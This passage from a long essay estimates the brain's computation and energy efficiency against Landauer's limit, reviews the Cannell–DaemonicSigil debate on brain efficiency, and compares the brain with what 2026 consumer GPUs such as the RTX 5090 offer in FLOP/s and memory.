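Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the principle in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012). They used a laser to hold a microscopic bead in a trap with two wells, so that the bead's position stored one bit. They erased the bit by moving the bead into one chosen well, whichever well it had started in. The average heat released fell as the erasures got slower, levelling off at kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. This supports the principle in a device built for the purpose, but it isn't evidence that brains or ordinary computers come near the limit.

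The philosopher of science John Norton has long disputed how physicists use Landauer's principle. In his latest paper, *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), he distinguishes strong erasure from weak erasure. Both use one fixed procedure, whatever the memory holds. Strong erasure also leaves the surroundings in the same state every time, while weak erasure may leave a trace of the old bit in them. He agrees that strong erasure must dissipate a minimum amount of energy, but he finds no such minimum for weak erasure. His example of weak erasure is turning Szilard's one-molecule cylinder through ninety degrees. The molecule's horizontal position is then the same whichever half it was in, and only its height shows where it started.

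Norton's larger objection concerns thermal fluctuations, the random jostling of molecules. A process at the molecular scale needs to create entropy to be reasonably sure of running forwards. He argues that this is the main source of entropy in erasure and that most work on the subject wrongly ignores it. If he is right, real erasures always release more heat than Landauer's limit, and the limit has little practical importance. Wayne Myrvold replied in *Shakin' All Over* (2020) with a derivation of Landauer's principle that takes fluctuations into account and does not assume that any process can run without creating entropy. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003) answers a different complaint, that the principle is trivial. Bennett accepts that it is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thinks it still explains a good deal.

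If fluctuations raise the energy needed for each erasure, the brain can perform fewer erasures with the energy it has, so a ceiling calculated from kT ln 2 still holds but is higher than the true limit. Weak erasure is a more serious problem for the ceiling, because a brain that left traces of old bits in its waste heat might use less than the minimum energy. However, Norton says he knows of no single procedure that would do this, even for one molecule.

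### Dividing 20 watts by the limit

A watt is a joule per second, so 20 watts divided by 2.97 × 10^-21 joules gives about 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second. The inputs are not very controversial, and most estimates of the brain's power are between 10 and 20 watts. Perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signalling, such as keeping cells alive, and some of the rest goes to moving information without processing it. Carlsmith left these deductions out because together they would lower the result by less than a factor of ten.

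Starting from the brain's power use of 20 watts, Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) calculated a ceiling of 1.6 × 10^22 bit erasures per second, which other writers round to 2 × 10^22. This ceiling is about 2.4 times too high because he gave Landauer's limit at body temperature as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value. He probably used a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm, since kT log10 2 at 310 kelvin is 1.29 × 10^-21 joules.

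The other figure, 10^23, comes from *The thermodynamic cost of fast thought* (de Castro, 2012). The paper combines a theory of how people learn with Szilard's cylinder to argue that fast, intuitive thinking obeys Landauer's limit. It then says that a mind working at maximum efficiency could perform on the order of 10^23 operations per second, a number it takes from 1/k. This doesn't establish what a brain can do, because it includes no figure for the brain's power and 1/k is in kelvins per joule, which is not a rate. At 310 kelvin, 10^23 erasures per second would release about 300 watts, fifteen times what the brain uses.

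Even the corrected calculation is a simplification. Wolpert pointed out that Landauer's principle is about the drop in entropy at each step of a computation, whereas a brain constantly takes in new information, does many things at once, and keeps its total entropy roughly level. The brain also has more than one source and sink of heat. He thought a rigorous version would need a large research project, but he accepted the calculation as a rough first bound on erasures, good enough for a popular science journal though not for a physics journal. Riedel said he was very convinced that the brain erases no more than about 10^22 bits per second, the rounded figure that Carlsmith had put to him.

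### How much room the ceiling leaves

The ceiling of 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second, divided among 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, is 7 million to 70 million per synapse. A synapse receives about one spike per second or fewer. The ceiling therefore allows at least 7 million erasures per arriving spike, whereas Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate allowed at most 100 FLOP. Sandberg also estimated how much information is lost as neurons fire. His simple model, in which each spike loses about one bit, gave only 10^11 bits per second for the whole brain.

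The brain could be near the ceiling only if cells did a great deal of unseen computing internally. The physicist Jared Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University, thought this very implausible. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, he said that neurons differ little between species, and that it is hard to believe animals with very few of them do large computations inside each one. Anyone who proposes this would have to explain when in evolution it began. Kaplan expected the true amount of computing to be many orders of magnitude below the ceiling. He compared using this ceiling to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election.

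### From erasures to FLOP

An ordinary FLOP takes in two n-bit numbers and returns one, so the computer erases at least n bits unless it saves them. The circuits also erase bits during the calculation. Carlsmith cites Hänninen and colleagues (2011), who found that the most efficient digital circuits for multiplying two n-bit numbers erase about 8n² bits. Real chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches, and a multiplication can involve thousands of transistors.

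The table shows how many FLOP/s would be possible with 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second under different assumptions. Carlsmith also cites the transistor counts.

| What one FLOP erases | Bits | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| A single bit | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| One 8-bit number | 8 | 8 × 10^20 |
| One 32-bit number | 32 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit multiplication, most efficient digital circuit | 512 | 1 × 10^19 |
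| 8-bit multiplication, one bit for each transistor | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 32-bit multiplication, one bit for each transistor | 20,000 | 3 × 10^17 |

The lower figures in the table may not be safe to use as a tighter ceiling on F. The table is for an ideal computer that does conventional arithmetic on 20 watts, and the brain may not do anything like conventional arithmetic. If the brain gets more useful work out of each erasure than a digital multiplier does, F could be higher than those figures.

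Carlsmith illustrates this by extending his bridge analogy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. If it is steel, the limit on mortar doesn't cap the number of bricks a new one would need, because a piece of steel that does the same job as a brick might need far less than a pound of mortar.

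Converting erasures to FLOP requires an assumption about the brain, which Carlsmith splits into two claims. The first is that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average. The second is that one FLOP is enough, on average, to capture what matters about such an operation. If both are true, F is at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the figure in the first row of the table.

Riedel and Kaplan both found this reasonable. Riedel argued that perception consists largely of throwing information away. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons carry its position and speed to the eye, and the brain has to reduce this to a decision to dodge left or right. He also observed that human-written software is full of steps that lose information. Kaplan argued that computers rarely do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it, so there is usually about one erasure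 per operation. He could imagine exceptions, such as a long series of transformations of an image, but expected them to change the total only modestly.

These are expectations about how computation usually works, and the brain could be unusual. Riedel's conclusion also depended on a digital computer being able to simulate the brain's computation without much overhead. He thought there was a small chance that this was false, though he said he would find that fairly shocking. Carlsmith thought the two claims were plausible but did not find these arguments decisive. He was more impressed by signs that the brain's signals use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires, an argument that does not depend much on the principle itself.

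### The loophole of reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information, and a computer can in principle avoid nearly all such steps. An operation is logically reversible if its input can always be worked out from its output. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original bits. *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* explains that such gates can compute any function, in principle without releasing heat.

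A reversible program has to keep a record of its intermediate results, which would fill up the memory. In a method devised by Charles Bennett of IBM, the computer copies out the answer and then runs the program backwards, which returns the record to its blank starting state without erasing it. According to Riedel, a version that Bennett published in 1989 makes a program at worst two or three times slower.

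If the brain computed like this, the number of bits it erases would be a poor measure of how much computing it does. Carlsmith gives the example of splitting a number into its two prime factors. Each such number has only one pair of prime factors, so the answer contains the same information as the question. The calculation therefore needs no erasures in theory, but it can still take a very large number of FLOP.

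The physicists disagreed about whether the loophole is real. Wolpert thought it wasn't, at least for a computer that people want to use more than once, because they have to erase the old input and everything the program stored along the way before the next problem, which cancels the energy savings. He added that physicists who work on this now consider reversible computing unworkable. Riedel accepted that inputs and outputs have to be erased, but pointed out that most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate steps than for inputs and outputs, often exponentially more.

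Riedel has the stronger argument about the ceiling. Running the program backwards clears the intermediate record, so only the inputs and outputs are left to erase, and a brain has few of these. Even if each of the roughly one million nerve fibres from each eye delivered 1,000 bits per second, the two eyes would supply 2 × 10^9 bits per second, less than a trillionth of what the ceiling permits. Erasing inputs therefore takes too little energy to close the loophole.

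A better reason to discount reversible computing is that the brain probably doesn't use it. Riedel and Kaplan regard reversible hardware as extraordinarily hard to build. Kaplan mentioned quantum computers, a kind of reversible computer, which were still rudimentary and hard to keep running when he spoke in 2020. He doubted that anything as big and warm as a brain works that way. Christiano, the Open Philanthropy adviser, suggested that if evolution had access to useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility means that the ceiling on F depends on biology as well as physics.

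### What a ceiling can show

The limit method is most useful against the highest estimates. Carlsmith considered it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If that is right, doing what a person does requires neither the 10^25 FLOP/s of a simulation of the brain's small molecules nor the 4 × 10^29 of Markram's molecular simulation. Kaplan thought the ceiling was a helpful reply to people who say we have no idea how much computing the brain does. Wolpert said anyone who believes the brain needs much more than 10^22 FLOP/s has to answer this argument. The ceiling does not limit how much computing it would take to copy a brain's workings in full. It also does not rule out the estimate of 2 × 10^21 from the networks that imitate single neurons, which is below it.

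A ceiling is much less useful for deciding whether a PC is powerful enough. If F is at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, then a machine with 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s has enough processing speed. But the ceiling is compatible both with an F of 10^13 FLOP/s, which would make a machine with 10^14 FLOP/s fast enough, and with an F of 10^20 FLOP/s, which would probably make it far too slow. Landauer's limit therefore can neither support nor refute premise 2 of the argument about PCs.

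A forecast posted on an online forum in 2026 treated a ceiling on the brain's computing as a requirement for human-level intelligence. Its author took 2 × 10^22 and 10^23 operations per second from Sandberg and de Castro. To convert these to FLOP/s, the author divided by 409, the number of logic gates in a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers if each exclusive-or gate counts as five simpler ones. This gave 5 × 10^19 and 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

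The author called these results guesses at an upper bound and reasoned, soundly, that the hardware problem will be more or less solved once computers reach them. On the author's trend line, the fastest supercomputers will do so between 2031 and 2033. But the author then treated the same numbers as the minimum that hardware must reach. Because commercial machine-learning hardware is about four orders of magnitude slower than the top supercomputers, the author concluded that it would not achieve human-level AI until roughly 2077. An upper bound cannot support that conclusion, because much slower machines might already be fast enough.

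Dividing the corrected ceiling of 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second by 409 gives 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about a third of the lower benchmark. It is doubtful that this division gives an upper bound, because it assumes that one FLOP can replace any 409 erasures in the brain. The author suggests that evolution probably made brains efficient in their use of logical operations. If so, 409 erasures in a brain may accomplish more than one addition does, and the true bound would be higher.

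The forecast's lower benchmark, 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, is 50,000 times higher than Carlsmith's 10^15, and its upper benchmark is 200,000 times higher. At Byrnes's rating, an RTX 4090 falls short of the forecast's lower benchmark by a factor of 600,000, but short of Carlsmith's by a factor of only 12. The Fugaku supercomputer would count as too slow by the forecast's standard, but it exceeds Carlsmith's benchmark by a factor of 400.

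The choice of threshold affects the date just as much. Suppose that ordinary machine-learning hardware performed about 10^14 FLOP/s in 2026. Its speed would have to double about every 2.7 years to reach 5 × 10^19 in 2077. At that rate it would pass 10^15 in about 2035, more than forty years earlier. The date of 2077 therefore comes mainly from using a loose upper bound as if it were an estimate of what the brain needs. The 2035 date is not a better forecast of human-level AI, since 10^15 may be too low and the right software may not exist by then.

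## How far brains and chips are from Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit can also be used to measure efficiency. The limit, kT ln 2, is the least heat released by erasing one bit. Dividing the energy that a brain or chip uses for one operation by this amount shows how far above the limit it runs. Some writers on AI use such ratios to predict how much hardware can still improve. Published ratios for the brain range from 1.26 to about 10^11.

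### Energy per operation

A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. Landauer's limit for erasing one bit, kT ln 2, is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so each FLOP uses nearly 7 million times that minimum.

The RTX 4090, the graphics card in Byrnes's estimate, performs 8.25 × 10^13 FLOP/s and draws 450 watts, according to manufacturers' specifications collected in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025). It uses about 5.5 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP, or 1.8 billion times the limit. On these figures, the brain does about 270 times as much arithmetic per joule as the card.

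Other chips come closer to the brain's efficiency. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that the chips then available performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, assuming 8-bit numbers. The brain is only five times as efficient as such a chip.

None of these ratios is a true efficiency, because one FLOP erases many bits. If a 32-bit multiplication erases one bit for each of about 20,000 transistors, its limit is about 6 × 10^-17 joules, and the RTX 4090 is about 90,000 times above that limit instead of 1.8 billion times. Nobody knows how many bits the brain erases while doing the work of one FLOP, so its ratio can't be corrected in the same way.

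Physiological figures don't require converting brain activity to FLOP. Sandberg cites a calculation by Karlheinz Meier that a spike takes 10^-10 joules and its transmission across one synapse takes 10^-14 joules, or 3.4 million times Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. Counting molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, gives the same numbers, with a transmission using about 10^5 molecules at 10^-19 joules each. Merkle calculated in 1989 that a spike uses 5 × 10^-15 joules each time it jumps past a gap in the axon's insulation, or 1.7 million times the limit.

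Much of the brain's energy goes to maintaining cells' resting voltage rather than to signaling. In Lennie's energy budget, this takes 28% of the total for neurons and 10% for glia. Spikes take 13%, and releasing and recycling neurotransmitters, including the associated movement of calcium, takes about 1%. Together, spikes and transmission use about 3 of the brain's 20 watts. If only those 3 watts count, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses about a million times Landauer's limit per FLOP.

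### How the operation count decides the answer

The physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed in 2015 that a digital computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that closing the gap with the brain would take about 120 years. In reply, Sandberg warned that assuming a number of operations per second for the brain and then calculating the energy required "will give you any answer you want". He worked out that Krauss's power figure implies about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain. At the RTX 4090's efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 5,500 watts.

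The table divides the same 20 watts by different counts. Sandberg's report contains both the first and last counts, though the multiples here use the correct value of kT ln 2.

| What counts as an operation | Operations per second | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One bit lost per spike | 10^11 | 7 × 10^10 |
| One FLOP, at the low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^13 | 7 × 10^8 |
| One FLOP, at Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 7 × 10^6 |
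| One FLOP, at the high end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^17 | 7 × 10^4 |
| One FLOP of a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation of every synapse | 10^21 | 7 |

Sandberg concluded from the last case that synapses are "actually fairly computationally efficient". But that conclusion is based on the amount of computation needed to simulate synapses in detail, which may be far more than the useful computation they do.

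Ma and Guo's paper shows how much the result depends on what is counted. They report that the human brain runs at only 1.26 times Landauer's limit, an efficiency of 79%. They assume that it performs 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s and that each FLOP erases 128 bits. At kT ln 2 per bit, the minimum power is 2.37 watts, and the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication.

The assumed rate comes from an estimate of how much the brain can store. In Ma and Guo's model, groups of neurons store information as repeating patterns of spikes, and the capacity depends on how precisely the brain can distinguish spike times. They set this precision to the Planck time, 5.39 × 10^-44 seconds, often treated as the shortest meaningful interval in physics. The timing of one spike within 20 milliseconds can then carry 138 bits, compared with about 4 bits at a precision of one millisecond. They also assume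 that small groups of neurons nest inside larger ones in four layers. The resulting capacity is 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. They convert this to FLOP/s by assuming that the brain processes all of it every 50 milliseconds and that each FLOP involves three 64-bit numbers.

The paper's conservative storage estimate, which leaves out the nesting, is 8.24 × 10^15 bytes. The same conversion then gives 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which puts the brain more than 1,100 times above the limit instead of 1.26 times. The paper treats the closeness of the 1.26 result to the limit as support for its model, but this shows only that the assumed count happens to fit the energy supply.

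### Yudkowsky and Cannell on the brain's efficiency

The best-known dispute about these ratios is between Yudkowsky and Jacob Cannell, who has a background in graphics programming and deep learning. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Yudkowsky called the brain's computation "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit". He said this was because neurons must pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane before they can fire again. For a brain running on 20 watts, his ratio implies about 1.3 × 10^16 necessary bit erasures per second, which is plausible but has not been measured.

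In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argued that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical efficiency limit for a machine of its size. He thinks that if so, chips will have little left to gain when human-level AI arrives, and progress afterwards will be slower. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than hardware could be, chips could keep improving by about that much after matching it.

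His case has three main steps, and the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil answered each of them in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023).

**Reliable switching.** Random thermal motion can flip a bit if too little energy holds it in place. Cannell calculated that a bit held by 0.02 electronvolts, roughly the limit of kT ln 2 at room temperature, is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about 1% of the time, and reliable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, or about fifty times the limit. DaemonicSigil replied that a machine needs this energy to hold the bit but does not have to lose it as heat. It can recover most of the energy when it erases the bit, and the engineer Michael Frank says so in one of Cannell's sources. Cannell answered that Frank was describing hypothetical reversible machines, and that ordinary ones lose all of the energy.

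DaemonicSigil is right about the physics, since the derivation of Landauer's limit requires energy to be dissipated only for the information lost. Cannell is right about ordinary transistors, so the factor of fifty comes from a particular way of building switches.

**Analog multiplication.** Cannell treats a synapse as a device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight, using a flow of charged particles whose number varies randomly. A count of N particles varies by about the square root of N, so telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell estimates about 100,000, which he says matches the number of ions that cross the membrane in a typical transmission. He calculates that the brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt for all its multiplications.

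DaemonicSigil calculates that Cannell's method requires about 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication, while a digital device could in principle use less than 0.32. But the lower figure covers only erasing the two 8-bit inputs, so it holds only if every step in between is reversible. The most efficient conventional circuit that Carlsmith cites erases 512 bits, which would take about 10 electronvolts at Landauer's limit. A circuit with 3,000 transistors that each lose 1 electronvolt would use 3,000 electronvolts. Cannell's figure is therefore reasonable for familiar technology but hundreds of times too high as a physical minimum.

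The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well, but the synapse measurements he cites average around 5 bits. By the square-root rule, 5 bits would take only about 1,000 particles. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but he expects the most precise ones to use most of the energy.

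A commenter on the dispute doubted that a process that releases about 10,000 molecules per spike and then pumps them all back could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse has to store a weight, multiply by it and update it, and that using many molecules keeps noise down. The commenter did not think this explained why the brain needs so many. Settling the point would require knowing how precise each synapse must be for the brain's tasks, and F is so uncertain because we don't know this.

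Wiring takes up most of the volume of both brains and chips. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which loses energy when it copies a bit to the next. This gives a minimum of about 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit for each millimetre, close to what the wires in real chips use. The model's minimum for the brain is 0.1 to 1 watt.

DaemonicSigil objected that moving a bit does not erase it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that light signals need components too bulky for the short connections on a chip, that superconducting wires are impractical, and that ordinary wires always lose energy. Byrnes, who has worked on the physics of wires, rejected the tiles. When the voltage at one end of a wire 0.1 millimetres long rises over 0.1 nanoseconds, the voltage along the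 whole wire rises with it, so no part of the wire holds a separate bit that another part has to copy.

Another participant tested Cannell's minimum against a real product, a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long. The cable loses 0.906 watts of a 1-watt, 5-gigahertz signal as heat. Its theoretical capacity is about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the lowest figure Cannell allowed. The calculation assumes an ideal receiver, and a thick cable cannot replace the wires on a chip, but the result still shows that Cannell's figure is not a physical limit.

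### What the contest settled

In his exchange with DaemonicSigil, Cannell conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning computers that are not reversible, and said he had nearly always meant this. He argued that Yudkowsky must also have meant non-reversible computers, since the energy used to pump ions would be irrelevant to a comparison with a reversible one.

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) invited people to check Cannell's technical claims. The organiser was impressed by the analysis but felt unable to judge whether it was correct. He or she at first found DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing because it seemed to rely on reversible computing. The contest drew more than 100 comments. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and spxtr won $150 each.

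The prizes went to arguments that a self-described layman judged new and substantial, so they don't establish who was right. The organiser did become much more sceptical of Cannell and called the tile model "likely invalid", but still found many of his points about design trade-offs sensible.

Cannell also made an argument that does not use tiles. He wrote that graphics processors are one to two orders of magnitude from their own practical limits, and that the brain does a similar amount of computing on about a thirtieth of the power, so the brain must be close to the limits. But a commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* pointed out that Carlsmith's FLOP figures estimate the computation needed to model the brain, not the computation it performs, so they cannot show how efficient it is.

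### How much better chips can get

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that chips can become about 200 times more efficient within the current technology. Cannell allowed for a similar improvement in graphics processors, of roughly 10 to 100 times, but expected less than 10 times in practice because denser chips are hard to cool.

A 200-fold gain on 10^13 FLOP per joule would give 2 × 10^15. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain delivers the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, and conventional chips could eventually be 40 times as efficient. If matching it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain would still be 2.5 times as efficient as those chips. We therefore need a better estimate of F to settle even Cannell's narrower claim that the brain is near the limit for conventional computers.

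These figures cover only arithmetic, and moving data can use far more energy. Cannell calculated that a graphics processor which fetched every connection weight of a brain-sized network from memory 3 centimetres away would use almost 3,000 joules on each pass, or about 300 kilowatts at 100 passes per second. The brain avoids these transfers because each synapse stores its own weight. A data centre can reduce the energy per copy by using each fetched weight for many copies of the network at once, but a machine that runs a single copy cannot.

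Davidson and colleagues estimate that technology beyond today's transistors could improve efficiency by about 6.5 orders of magnitude before reaching Landauer's limit. They assume that a FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits. They describe the limit as one for non-reversible computing, but a circuit could erase so few bits only if nearly all its intermediate steps were reversible. If a FLOP instead erases 512 bits, as in the most efficient conventional multiplier, the room for improvement is about 4.8 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and are not confident in its methods.

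Reversible computing could go beyond both figures. Besides needing to keep intermediate results, a reversible machine is, according to Cannell, very sensitive to disturbance and accumulates errors because it does not erase noise at every step as ordinary chips do. Correcting those errors requires erasing bits, which uses energy. DaemonicSigil was more hopeful about superconducting wires, since some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. In 2023 Cannell described the field as little more than Frank and some graduate students, and in 2025 Davidson and colleagues still wrote that reversible computing might not be possible.

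### What efficiency affects

None of these ratios bears on premise 2 of the argument about PCs, because how close a machine runs to Landauer's limit doesn't determine whether it has enough processing speed. If an RTX 4090 ran at the same speed on 45 watts instead of 450, it would be ten times as efficient but no closer to 10^15 FLOP/s.

Energy efficiency affects how fast a machine can run on a given amount of power. Cannell estimated that an artificial brain as efficient as a human one would use about 10 watts at the human brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, and 10 megawatts at a million times.

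Energy efficiency also affects the cost of running a human-level system, though perhaps not by enough to matter at first. One participant in the contest calculated that a server using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would still cost less per hour in electricity than the local minimum wage. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for at most 250 million such servers at 20 kilowatts each. He agreed that the supply of graphics processors was a much tighter constraint at the time. He added that energy efficiency matters more for robots because they have to carry their power supply.

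## What a machine on sale provides in arithmetic, memory and bandwidth

Premise 2 of the argument about PCs is that a machine on sale performs at least F operations per second, with the memory and bandwidth to use them. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 is the right card to test this premise on. It came out in 2025 and was still the most powerful consumer graphics card in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware expected no replacement before 2028 (*This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090*).

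### What the machines offer and cost

The table compares it with a large-memory workstation card that fits in a desktop PC and with an accelerator for data centres. The arithmetic figures are peak rates for 4-bit numbers.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold for | Gaming PCs | Workstations | Data centres |
| Peak FLOP/s, 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | about 2 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^16 |
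| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Power | 575 W | 600 W | up to 1,400 W |
| Price | about $6,500 (November 2026) | $13,250 (mid-2026) | not sold at retail |

The RTX 5090 figures come from Nvidia's architecture paper for its Blackwell consumer cards, and the accelerator's memory and bandwidth figures come from slides Nvidia (2025) presented at a chip conference. Nvidia's newer accelerator, Rubin, entered volume production in 2026. Sharma puts its bandwidth at about 22 TB/s and its power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts.

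The RTX 5090 had a list price of $1,999 at launch. Some sellers were asking as much as $12,000 for one in October, and the cheapest one in TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026) cost $6,499.99 after a $100 discount. The main cause of the increase is a shortage of memory chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* explains that memory makers have moved production to the high-margin chips that AI data centres use, which leaves fewer memory chips for graphics cards.

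Cards with more memory have also become much more expensive. The workstation price in the table comes from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250* and is probably out of date. In Poland, the same card cost 35,000 to 40,000 zł at the start of 2026 and as much as 80,000 zł by October, according to Spider's Web's *Sprawdziłem ceny GeForce RTX 5090. Przeraziłem się* (2026).

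An individual can still buy either card, so both count as commodity hardware. But a dollar now buys less than a third of the arithmetic it did at the RTX 5090's list price. Anyone whose forecast defines human-level hardware by its cost, as AI Impacts does, therefore can't assume that prices only fall.

### Why advertised speeds mislead

Nvidia's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises "3352 AI TOPS", or 3.352 × 10^15 operations per second. The card's rating for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 32 times lower, at 1.05 × 10^14. The table gives the ratings in between, in trillions of FLOP/s, alongside those of the RTX 4090 that Byrnes used.

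| Type of arithmetic | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, assuming half the values are zero | not supported | 3,352 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 1,676 |
| 8-bit, assuming half the values are zero | 1,321 | 1,676 |
| 8-bit | 661 | 838 |
| 8-bit, with totals kept at 32 bits | 330 | 419 |
| 16-bit, with totals kept at 32 bits | 165 | 210 |
| 32-bit, on general-purpose units | 83 | 105 |

Every row except the last is for tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so programs often need to keep running totals in a longer format.

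The rating in the top row also applies only when half of the program's parameters are zero, in a regular pattern. The card skips operations on those zeros, but the rating includes the skipped operations. A program whose parameters don't fit the pattern runs at half the advertised speed at best.

The headline figure also overstates progress. It is 2.5 times the RTX 4090's highest rating, but the new card is only 27% faster when both use 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. Memory bandwidth increased more, by 78%.

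These ratings explain why Byrnes and a commenter on his essay disagreed about the speed of the RTX 4090. Byrnes's figure of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s is the 32-bit rating, while the commenter's figure of up to 10^15 is near the 8-bit ratings.

Even the lower ratings are peaks, reached only when every arithmetic unit is busy at every moment. Sharma notes that real workloads fall well below them because of data movement, memory access and idle time. For 2026 he assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule, a quarter of the advertised 16-bit efficiency of an Nvidia B200 accelerator. The advertised figure applies only when half the values are zero, so his figure is about half of the true peak. At the same fraction of its peak, an RTX 5090 would deliver about 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is a reasonable estimate for a well-written program rather than a measurement.

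A program does much worse if it reads each of its parameters from memory once per step and does just one multiplication and one addition with it. At 16 bits per parameter, the card can read 9 × 10^11 parameters a second, so it performs only 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, under 1% of its 16-bit peak. With 4-bit parameters it reaches 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A language model writing text for a single user works roughly this way. A PC running one mind can't spread each read over many users, as a data centre can.

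### The card against estimates of the brain

The table divides different speeds of the RTX 5090 by the bottom, middle and top of the range Carlsmith found plausible for the brain. A result above 1 means the card is fast enough.

| Speed of the RTX 5090 | FLOP/s | ÷ 10^13 | ÷ 10^15 | ÷ 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised | 3.4 × 10^15 | 340 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| 4-bit peak, no zeros assumed | 1.7 × 10^15 | 170 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
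| Half of the 16-bit peak | 10^14 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 16-bit, each parameter read for one use | 1.8 × 10^12 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

If the brain's work takes 10^13 FLOP/s, the card is fast enough unless memory limits it. If it takes 10^17, even the card's highest rating is far too low. At 10^15, a program that can use 4-bit numbers and keep the card busy would just about reach human speed, while one that needs 16-bit numbers would run at about a tenth of that speed.

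Four bits may be slightly too few to represent a synapse's strength, and eight are more than enough. Half of the 8-bit peak is 2 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, depending on the precision the program uses for running totals. On arithmetic alone, the best consumer card of 2026 is therefore within a factor of ten of Carlsmith's central figure, but probably below it.

### Storing and reading the synapses

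Carlsmith's estimates take enough memory and bandwidth for granted, but he warns that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling.

Researchers usually estimate the brain's storage by multiplying the number of synapses by the information stored in each one's strength. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated the information per synapse from a tiny piece of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes showed how imprecisely the cell controls size. The pairs were so alike that the researchers could distinguish about 26 sizes across the whole range, which corresponds to log2 26, or about 4.7 bits per synapse. Size is a good guide to strength, but the figure may differ in other brain regions and species.

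At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 TB. This is about 1,800 times the memory of an RTX 5090 and 600 times that of the workstation card. With 10^15 synapses, the total is ten times as large. Sharma uses 10^15 bytes, or 1,000 TB, as a rough figure.

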